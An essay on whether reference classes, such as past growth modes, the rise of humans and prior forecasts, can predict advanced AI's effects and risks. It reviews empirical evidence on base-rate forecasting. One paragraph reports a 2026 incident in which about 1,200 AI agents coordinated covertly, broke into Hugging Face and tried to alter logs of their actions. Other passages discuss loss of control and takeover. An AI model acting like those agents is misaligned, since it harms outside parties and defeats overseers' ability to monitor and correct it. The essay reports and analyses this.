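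The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the conclusion follows almost trivially from the assumptions. If output responds more than proportionally to everything an economy can accumulate, growth explodes. If it responds even slightly less than proportionally, diminishing returns eventually slow growth. Davidson could answer that steady growth requires an exact balance between the two, and economists have struggled to explain why that balance should hold. The objection still shows that a few tasks AI cannot do could be enough to cause diminishing returns across the economy.

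### A more capable species

People who compare AI with the rise of humans are usually worried about who would be in control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do, because people are better at planning and working together. If AI systems became far more capable than people, human survival might depend on AI systems in the same way. Zach Freitas-Groff has tried to quantify the comparison using species extinctions.

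Supporters of this view think the comparison fits because it is about intelligence. A steam engine cannot make plans, and no earlier technology could compete with people in the abilities that gave them power over other animals. Supporters can also point out that the biological difference behind this power may have been small. Hanson told AI Impacts that research on human uniqueness traces language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear change in its architecture.

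Hanson himself, however, thinks one AI system is unlikely to leap far ahead of everything else, because he believes intelligence consists of many specialised tools that accumulate gradually. He had argued about this for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a much more sudden change. The rise of humans doesn't fully support either view. Language appeared perhaps 50,000 years ago and farming only about 10,000 years ago, so the human advantage built up very slowly, but it still gave humans decisive power over gorillas.

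Critics object that humans are a product of evolution and AI systems are not. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which favoured animals that competed successfully for food, mates and status. Developers choose what to train an AI system for and can discard a version that behaves badly, whereas gorillas had no control over how humans evolved. Hanson instead compares AI to an agent hired to act for someone, and says that research on such relationships does not find that the problems get worse when the agent is smarter.

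Supporters have a good answer to the point about dominance. People have mostly harmed other species without wanting to dominate them, for example by clearing forests to grow food. A capable AI system would need only a goal that conflicted with human interests to do similar harm. An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can act far outside their instructions without any evolutionary history. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test coordinated through an improvised message board. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

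OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, whereas gorillas could never have contained people. The incident therefore weakens the claim that designed systems do what their designers intend, but it does not show that people would lose control. Hanson's comparison also has a weakness. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks people place on one another work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, and no employer has ever hired an agent that capable. The rise of humans is a single case, so it gives a reason to take loss of control seriously but no frequency from which to calculate its probability.

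### Whether AI research now feeds on itself

Hanson describes a new growth mode as starting in a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. AI's growth looks somewhat similar. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that computing capacity for AI doubles about every seven months. But Hanson warns that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once they run into the limits of the wider economy. AI might be an exception if AI systems could speed up the research that improves them.

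AI systems already help to develop AI to some extent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to a later Anthropic figure cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 with people supervising them only in broad terms, and 26% by August. These are a company's reports about its own product, and lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. Most technologies also have some feedback of this kind. Engineers use computer chips to design better chips, for example. The important question is whether the feedback in AI is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

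Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and work out when it would happen. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research**, or how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. They estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability**, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
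- **The effect of capability on research**, or how much one more point on the index raises research productivity. Almost no direct evidence exists for this.

Progress accelerates on its own if the product is greater than 1. With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

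They think even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research also needs computing power. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect has been getting stronger, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from METR, the research group where Cunningham works, he and a co-author call their estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

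The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. Using these instead of 1 in the calculation would lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%, a range that includes the estimate of 9%. They still conclude that AI has not reached the threshold, though they think it is probably getting close. They calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

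Several things could hold it back. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and they may need more of it as models grow. Training a large model can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that AI may also help mainly with the easier improvements, like a robot that can reach only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested something similar using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster, in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models a late, highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they improved it very little.

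More copies of an AI system may not make up for such weaknesses. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which quantity can always replace quality, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates the range of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them.

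Even if AI research began to accelerate on its own, that would not yet be a growth mode in Hanson's sense, because a growth mode speeds up the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is likely to come first in narrow fields where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. It would spread further if AI also made companies richer and they spent the money on more chips and data. Most businesses show little sign of such gains so far. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

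## The view that AI has no valid reference class

Some writers think that nothing, including electricity and the rise of humans, is similar enough to AI to forecast from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, concludes that forecasters should reason about causes instead, and his own reasoning leads him to expect sudden and dangerous change. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI, and that governments should not restrict AI based on such estimates.

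### The exchange of October 2005

In a mailing-list thread that Hanson started by asking whether people overestimate technical change, Yudkowsky argued that no past situation was similar enough to permit an outside view of when AI would arrive. An outside view, he wrote, needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning that the same process produces every case and no case affects another, as with rolls of a die. He thought that comparing AI with a past event was only drawing an analogy, and that people usually chose their analogies after deciding what the answer should be. He also thought that any attempt to predict the date of AI's arrival would fail, whatever the method.

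Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo's article set no such requirement. He also proposed a reference class for events that supposedly have none, namely past predictions of events that the forecaster called unprecedented. Someone could check how many of these predictions came true and how long they took, then use a regression to adjust for their other features.

In the thread Hanson had started, Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would show. There was no ready-made list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would have to decide which counted, and would more easily remember those that fitted the expected answer. He asked why Hanson had not chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Kahneman's committee had faced no such choice, because other curriculum teams were obviously the right comparison.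 Yudkowsky refused to say what makes a class obvious, because he thought a list of criteria would only give people more ways to fool themselves.

Hanson answered that statistics can be done on any dataset. The analyst describes the cases, chooses a family of models, assigns a prior and updates it on the data. The result may be biased if the analyst leaves out cases because he knows which conclusion they support. But Hanson argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear models often beat experts' intuition.

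The comparison with linear models helps Hanson less than it seems to. Researchers learned that those models beat experts by checking both against many recorded outcomes, and nobody can do that for the arrival of advanced AI. Still, a researcher could count the cases in Hanson's proposed class, whereas Yudkowsky's appeal to common sense gave the two no way to settle whether a class was good enough.

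### Failed prophecies and reference class tennis

In a later LessWrong post, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a user called taw used the outside view to dismiss the Singularity, roughly the idea that superhuman AI will suddenly transform the world. According to taw, it belongs to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which is huge and has a success rate of 0%. The post places cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, in a class of promises of eternal life that taw considers equally unsuccessful.

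taw offers readers three ways to respond. They can accept a very low probability, as taw does. They can find a convincing class in which superhuman AI is likely. Or they can identify a kind of situation in which the outside view fails badly and people can nevertheless predict reliably.

Readers soon proposed other classes. One put cryonics with technologies that rescue people from what used to count as irreversible death, such as heart transplants. He acknowledged a weakness in his own suggestion, since his examples all concerned the heart, a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain. Another commenter put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also has a success rate of zero, and invited taw to respond. Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute reference class tennis, because each side answers the other's class with one of its own and neither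 has a reason to stop.

taw's class has a particular problem, which is that it counts beliefs and not events. Such a count measures how reliable the believers were, and people remember failed prophecies of a new world better than successful ones, which stop looking like prophecies once they come true. The rule also cannot tell a flying machine from a perpetual motion machine. Before the first aeroplane, nobody had built either. Yudkowsky argued in the comments that people could still have given the two very different probabilities without hindsight. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, whereas physics gave good reasons to think perpetual motion impossible.

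A commenter called Larks defended long-range outside views with better examples. In the 1890s people feared that the world would run out of coal, and in the 1960s they feared that it would run out of food. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected the economy to keep growing at 2–3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected that Larks had picked favourable cases, and asked how well the method would have predicted nuclear weapons, the moon landing or the internet. Larks replied that none of these had changed the growth trend. Both can be right, because past growth may be a good guide to future growth but almost no help in predicting which inventions will produce it.

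### Draws from one barrel

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, replied to taw and to a 2008 post by Hanson. Hanson had used his growth modes to forecast an economy that doubles every week or two. He had warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, and said that people like inside views partly because these let them show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky did not find the forecast convincing, but he objected more strongly to the suggestion that considering further arguments would probably make the forecast worse.

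That suggestion came from experiments on much smaller matters. In one, people who had described exactly how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early. They finished one day early, as they said they usually had in the past, so they would have predicted better by using their own record instead of their plans.

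Yudkowsky accepts this advice for homework because hundreds of students have handed in hundreds of essays, with much the same forces at work each time. For the advice to apply, he says, the new case must differ from past cases no more than they differ from each other. A forecaster can then reasonably stop and make a prediction. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI is much too different from farming and industry to meet this condition, and that experiments on homework cannot show otherwise.

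On its own, however, the condition is easiest to meet with a class whose members have little in common. Hanson could say that AI differs from industry no more than industry differs from hunting. But his class fails the other requirement of the barrel comparison, that there be plenty of draws. He had only three or four past cases, and a forecaster needs a great many to learn anything when they vary enormously.

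Yudkowsky could also propose a reference class for self-improving AI, containing the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what only evolution had done before. From this class he would conclude that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking far too cautious. But he does not rely on it, because which class looks right will depend on the outcome, and by then nobody will need the forecast. If one AI system rapidly improves itself and leaves everything else behind, as he expected, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, as Hanson expected, they will say it was like the invention of farming. If nothing much happens, as taw expected, they will compare it to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

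His alternative is to reason from causes to weak, qualitative predictions. He predicts, for example, that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly, and locally, without the whole economy speeding up too. He gives no date or rate. This avoids false precision, but a prediction that something will happen "eventually" is very hard to prove wrong. People can also choose a causal story to suit a conclusion they already hold, just as they can choose a reference class.

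Hanson replied in the comments that Yudkowsky had been unfair to him, because he had offered many arguments besides the growth projection and had kept debating long after 2008. He also thought that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Outside views rely on categories based on surface features that people know to be useful, while inside views use categories about a thing's inner workings and longer chains of inference. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are categories of the second kind. Hanson asked Yudkowsky to say what details these categories leave out and how well other people had predicted with them.

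This is a good reply, because causal reasoning also groups AI with other things. Yudkowsky's answer was that each side should list the events it is using as evidence, without the labels, and judge how much we can learn about AI from them. He thought farming would then seem like very weak evidence. Listing the events makes a weak comparison easier to spot, but people can still disagree about how much each event matters.

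The two sides could not agree on a reference class even for contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious class was previous examples of contact. A critic in the thread asked why he did not instead extend the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advanced, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *The Outside View’s Domain*, using an argument from Plato. Socrates says that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death as death comes from life, and therefore souls survive. Yudkowsky imagines that if Plato had known the research on inside and outside views, Socrates could have used it to dismiss objections.

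### From coin tosses to extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a narrower claim than Yudkowsky's. They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but they don't mind researchers making them. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and in their view a probability can be part of that justification only if the forecaster can explain where the number came from.

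One possible source is past frequencies, whose reliability they place on a spectrum. Past experience is a very good guide to a coin toss. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for selling car insurance. Past frequencies are a less reliable guide to Grexit, the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. Tetlock has suggested several reference classes for it, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions.

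Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is much harder to find a valid reference class for human extinction from AI than for Grexit. They mention attempts to estimate the risk from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. They argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties in forecasting the risk.

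Forecasters can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. To estimate the risk that an asteroid wipes out humanity, scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent model for AI, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance, not a physical system.

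That leaves the judgement of forecasters, who disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not tell us whom to believe, because ordinary scoring barely penalises forecasters for overestimating very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher on a common scoring rule.

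Their figure is so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions and every true probability were below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the same rule. A tournament could therefore show who overestimates ordinary rare events. But it could not show that skill at forecasting those events carries over to extinction, so the difficulty is again whether the past cases resemble the new one.

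### Whether this fits their use of past technologies

A year later, the same two writers based much of *AI as Normal Technology* on steam engines and electric motors. This is mostly consistent with the 2024 essay, which allowed that past breakthroughs can give qualitative insights and supported forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, on which forecasters can build a track record. A reference class can be informative about one question and useless for another. A factory that adopts AI faces many of the problems that earlier factories faced with electric motors, but human extinction has no comparable precedent.

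Even for diffusion, the comparison could fail if AI began to improve itself rapidly. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project expects this to start within two to ten years.

More seriously, Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice is in tension with their argument about reference classes. If that argument is right, past technologies cannot show whether the risk of extinction is high or low. Yet in their 2024 essay they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this when they thought the forecasts were so unreliable.

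Their essay gives part of an answer by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, and by recommending policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Placing the burden there is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence about the risk. Someone who fears an irreversible disaster could reasonably place it on the companies building AI instead.

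### Whether any event is unique

According to Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, nothing is 100% unique, and superforecasters look for comparison classes even for events such as the hunt for the warlord Joseph Kony.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree. The disagreement is about how far the method works, and Tetlock accepts that it has a limit. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) is a reply to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had attacked forecasting tournaments for neglecting rare disasters. The tournaments used questions that would soon have an answer and whose outcomes experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods will probably help less as events get rarer, with the benefit eventually falling towards zero. Nobody knows how rare an event must be before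 that happens.

They still think people cannot avoid probabilities. Governments can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, and when they choose which ones to prepare for, they judge, openly or not, which are more likely. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they remark that governments do not worry much about alien invasions, for which nobody has a base rate either. Their argument therefore works better against precise figures for AI than against rough judgements that one danger is more likely than another.

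Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, accepts that superhuman AI is unprecedented but still collects reference classes for it. He replies to Yudkowsky that a reference class should start a discussion rather than end it. He finds the complaint about "reference class tennis" informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

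When he looked at how often species died out because a far more intelligent one had appeared, his weighted average was 6.7%, or 0.5% when he used a geometric mean. For known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, no estimate exceeded 0.056%. Someone very worried about AI is therefore probably relying on the comparison with humans and other animals. Across all his classes and ways of combining them, the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

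The range covers most of the numbers that forecasters argue about, and its top is about 1,700 times its bottom. It gives some reason to doubt people who think extinction is nearly certain, but it doesn't show whether 0.4% or 12% is closer. It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that these cases come from different barrels. Freitas-Groff counts it as an advantage that people tend to stay near the first number they consider, since a reference class can start them in the right region. But if the class isn't relevant, the same tendency will keep them near a number that has nothing to do with AI.

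## Whether starting from base rates makes forecasts more accurate

Hanson claims that even a crude outside view usually beats an inside view. Researchers have tested claims like this on student assignments, railways, strikes and elections. Base rates helped in most of these tests, though often only slightly. They helped more with correcting consistent overestimates or underestimates than with distinguishing one case from another.

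### Students and their deadlines

The planning fallacy is Kahneman and Tversky's name for the common mistake of feeling sure that your own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross reported five studies of it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). Students in a classroom survey recalled finishing about two thirds of their past projects later than expected.

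For the first study, the researchers telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average, the students estimated 34 days and took more than 55. Both averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. When the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 49 days, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

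Even so, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. They knew a lot about how their own thesis compared with other people's, but were badly wrong about how long theses take. A base rate can correct that error, but it can't replace what the students knew about their own thesis.

Buehler and colleagues then asked other students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 70% of the thoughts they voiced were plans for the work ahead, and only 7% were about their past experience. This suggested that predictions might improve if people thought about the past first.

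The researchers tried it on 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. They randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. The second group first recalled how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern and described a plausible way that could happen. The computer recorded when each student finished.

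| | Prediction only | Recalled the past | Recalled the past and applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error in either direction, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Remembering the past made almost no difference to students' predictions. They wrote that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but then predicted they would finish this assignment much earlier. They may have thought their past delays were irrelevant. Students who finished the tutorial late tended to blame something temporary and specific to it, which gave them no reason to expect the same next time.

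The third group's predictions were no longer optimistic on average, but they were no more accurate. They missed by about as many days as the other groups' predictions, and were too pessimistic as often as too optimistic. This would be a real improvement for someone planning a hundred assignments, because the errors would largely cancel out, but it would help much less with a single assignment.

The students' forecasts would have been even less accurate if they had simply predicted finishing about a day before the deadline, as their record suggested. The deadlines averaged ten and a half days, so they would have predicted roughly nine days, but they took less than seven. A pure outside view would therefore have been about two and a half days too pessimistic on average, while the group that ignored the past was only 1.3 days too optimistic. Perhaps an hour-long tutorial was easier than the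 assignments the students had in mind.

This result is a problem for the strongest form of the advice. *Planning Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever is special about this one. It says of the resulting estimate, "This answer is true. Deal with it." The post limits the advice to projects broadly similar to past ones, but short assignments with deadlines seem to qualify. The advice would have helped the Japanese students in the essay experiment described earlier but not the Canadian students, so a person's own record can be a poor reference class even when it looks like the obvious one.

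Outsiders' forecasts can also be wrong. In the last of the five studies, observers predicted when the students would finish. They made more use of the students' past experience than the students did, but overestimated how long the work would take.

### Railways, roads and budgets

Large construction projects offer a better test, because planners have written records of what they expected and what happened. In Flyvbjerg's procedure, the planner first chooses a class of completed projects similar to the new one and works out how far each one's final cost exceeded its estimate. This gives a distribution of overruns. The planner then decides what risk of going over budget is acceptable, and uses the distribution to find the amount, called an uplift, that must be added to the new project's estimate to reduce the risk to that level.

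The British Treasury gave the method its first official use. Its 2003 guidance noted that people who appraise public projects are systematically too optimistic, and told them to make explicit adjustments based on evidence. For transport, the adjustments came from Flyvbjerg, Glenting and Rønnest (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, which they wrote for the Department for Transport. Their main figures were these:

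| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

Suppose engineers estimate that a new railway will cost £1 billion. If it is like past rail projects, a budget of £1.4 billion has an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £1.57 billion cuts the risk of an overrun to one in five. Bridges and tunnels typically overran by less than railways, but some had very large overruns, so the same reduction in risk requires a much larger extra sum. For computer systems, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors could only repeat an earlier range of 10% to 200%. They had no distribution of overruns, so a planner could not choose a level of risk and look up how much to add to the estimate.

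The procedure starts from the engineers' estimate and corrects it by the amount that similar estimates were wrong in the past. This keeps what the engineers know about the particular railway, which can be informative, as the thesis students' predictions were about who would finish first. But it requires a record of past forecasts as well as past outcomes, whereas a simple base rate needs only the outcomes.

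The method spread quickly. The American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005 (*From Nobel Prize to project management*), and several European governments adopted it. Endorsements show only that people found the method persuasive. The evidence that it improves forecasts comes from comparing it with other methods on projects whose results are known.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) uses data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with the most common traditional methods. These included Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates a project thousands of times with randomly varied durations and costs for each task, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate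 for both cost and time. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with unaided guesses, because both of these traditional methods are serious attempts at an inside view.

The gains can be small, however. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam describe a preliminary study of 52 projects in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which features make two projects similar, and built reference classes from the six best features. On average, the method improved time forecasts by 4.3 percentage points and cost forecasts by 2.6.

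When the researchers enlarged the uplift to allow for the spread of past errors, the forecasts became worse than the original ones, by 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. They suspect that the larger uplift overcorrected. The same caution applies to the last column of the British table, because a budget with only a 20% risk of overrun is deliberately too high for most projects. Such a budget is a sensible precaution but not a best guess at the cost.

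Servranckx and colleagues also found that reference classes defined by more features mostly produced better forecasts, with the largest gains at five features. They conclude that the closer similarity outweighed the loss of cases. Lovallo and Kahneman advise choosing a class that is both broad and comparable, but 52 projects are a very small sample for settling how to balance the two. Even if each feature had only two values, five features would divide the projects into 32 classes, averaging fewer than two projects each.

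Other researchers dispute Flyvbjerg's explanation of cost overruns. He attributes them to optimism and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters keep an estimate low to win approval. Peter Love, who studies construction, and his colleagues argue that much of the extra cost comes from changes to a project after the first estimate. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply that such changes recur from project to project, so planners who leave them out of their estimates are showing the bias he describes.

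The cause of an overrun matters less for forecasting than this exchange suggests, because past overruns include the cost of late changes whoever was to blame. The choice of starting estimate matters more. In a note on rail projects, the Department for Transport points out that its measure of optimism bias compares the final cost with an estimate that excludes contingency. A bias of 20% therefore does not mean that planners were 20% short of money. Adding the full uplift to a budget that already contains a contingency would count part of the risk twice.

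An uplift might also change the outcome it is meant to predict, if people spend a larger budget because it is available. The tutorial experiment gives a little evidence on this. Students who predicted a later finish did not finish later, but students with a two-week deadline took 9.1 days, compared with 4.3 for those with a one-week deadline. A published budget is more like the deadline, which everyone knew about, than like a private forecast. The correction is also less useful if promoters want a low figure, since they can look for a reference class that gives one. Flyvbjerg himself thinks the method has little potential where politics is the main reason for bad estimates.

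### Tournaments and language models

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of questions, such as whether a war will spread or a government will fall. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and Mellers led in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and those volunteers made more accurate forecasts than the ones who didn't take it.

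The course taught people to look for comparison classes (the project's term for reference classes), but also to average several estimates and watch for common biases. The random assignment therefore shows that the course as a whole helped, but not how much of the benefit came from base rates. Researchers who later analysed forecasters' written explanations found that the top forecasters referred to comparison classes more often. This is only a correlation, because people who take the trouble to find a comparison class may also read more news and revise their forecasts more often.

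Language models allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can give the same model the same question twice and change only the instructions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 yes-or-no questions and four models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The questions included whether X would declare bankruptcy that year and whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier.

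The researchers compared 37 sets of instructions with a plain request for a probability. In one set, "Base Rate First", they told the model to start with the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the circumstances of the case, which is very close to Kahneman's advice. In another, they asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

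In the main analysis, Base Rate First improved the score by 0.011 and the question about 100 cases improved it by 0.014. Differences that small could easily have arisen by chance among so many prompts. A simpler analysis gave slightly larger gains, which were statistically significant even after a correction for the number of prompts. But that analysis treated the answers as independent, although every prompt used the same 100 questions, some harder than others. The researchers had chosen the stricter analysis as their main one before they saw the results, and it deserves more weight.

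A second study makes the gain look more doubtful. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the most promising instructions and also tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The two base-rate prompts together improved the score by only 0.004, and Base Rate First combined with an instruction to think step by step made no difference. Asking for several reference classes or for analogies had also made almost no difference in the first study.

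Any gain may have come from making the models slightly more sceptical rather than from finding good reference classes. In the first study, the two base-rate prompts produced the lowest average forecasts, at just under 43%, against 45% for the plain request. Questions about whether something will happen by the end of the month often have the answer no, so a prompt that lowered a model's forecasts could improve its score even if the model chose its reference classes badly.

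Telling the models to start from a prior and update it on the specific information made the score worse by 0.030, a large and unexpected effect given how closely this advice resembles Base Rate First. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing it properly. This prompt also produced forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt did, so it may have made the models more confident without making them better informed.

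The study shows that telling these models to use base rates did little, but it doesn't show that base rates are of little use. A model may already consider them without being told. For some of the questions, including the one about the airport, the base rate is close to 50%, so it hardly improves on a guess. Newer models might also respond differently.

### Structured analogies

When there are too few past cases to calculate a frequency, forecasters usually use an analogy. People tend to stop at the first one that supports what they already think. American environmental officials approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing it only with Milford Haven, a British port. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

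*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) proposed a more disciplined way to forecast from analogies. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes their similarities to and differences from the present situation, and rates their similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present situation. The administrator then follows a fixed rule and uses the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar as the forecast.

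One of their examples is a hostile bid for a telephone company. An expert listed a bank takeover he had experienced himself and rated it 8. He rated a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of facilities 3. In the bank takeover, the bidder had succeeded at about its original price, so the rule forecast the same outcome for the telephone company.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each conflict had between three and six possible outcomes, and guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts.

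The fixed rule was part of the reason. After listing their analogies, the experts made their own forecasts, which were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted his own analogies, the forecast was right only 25% of the time, while the rule was right 45% of the time.

Knowing several relevant cases also seemed to help. Forecasts from experts who listed one analogy were 38% accurate, compared with 56% for those who listed two or more. Forecasts were 49% accurate when the analogies came from the expert's own experience or that of someone close to them, and 37% accurate when the expert knew the analogies only at second hand. Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though this figure comes from only 23 forecasts. General experience didn't help, and people who had worked on conflicts for five years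 or more did slightly worse than the rest.

Green and Armstrong did not assign their experts to the two methods at random. They also moved 44 forecasts by experts who could not think of any analogy into the unaided group. This slightly raised that group's average, so it did not directly favor the analogies method. But it left the analogies group with only experts who could think of an analogy, and they might have forecast better under any method. Much of the difference also comes from the dam dispute, where experts using analogies were right 92% of the time and unaided experts 50%. Without it, the averages fall to 39% and 29%. In the telephone takeover, both groups did far worse than random guessing.

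There was little earlier evidence, and not all of it was favourable. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 test in which a structured method for using past cases predicted the sales of two promoted products no better than an expert buyer did.

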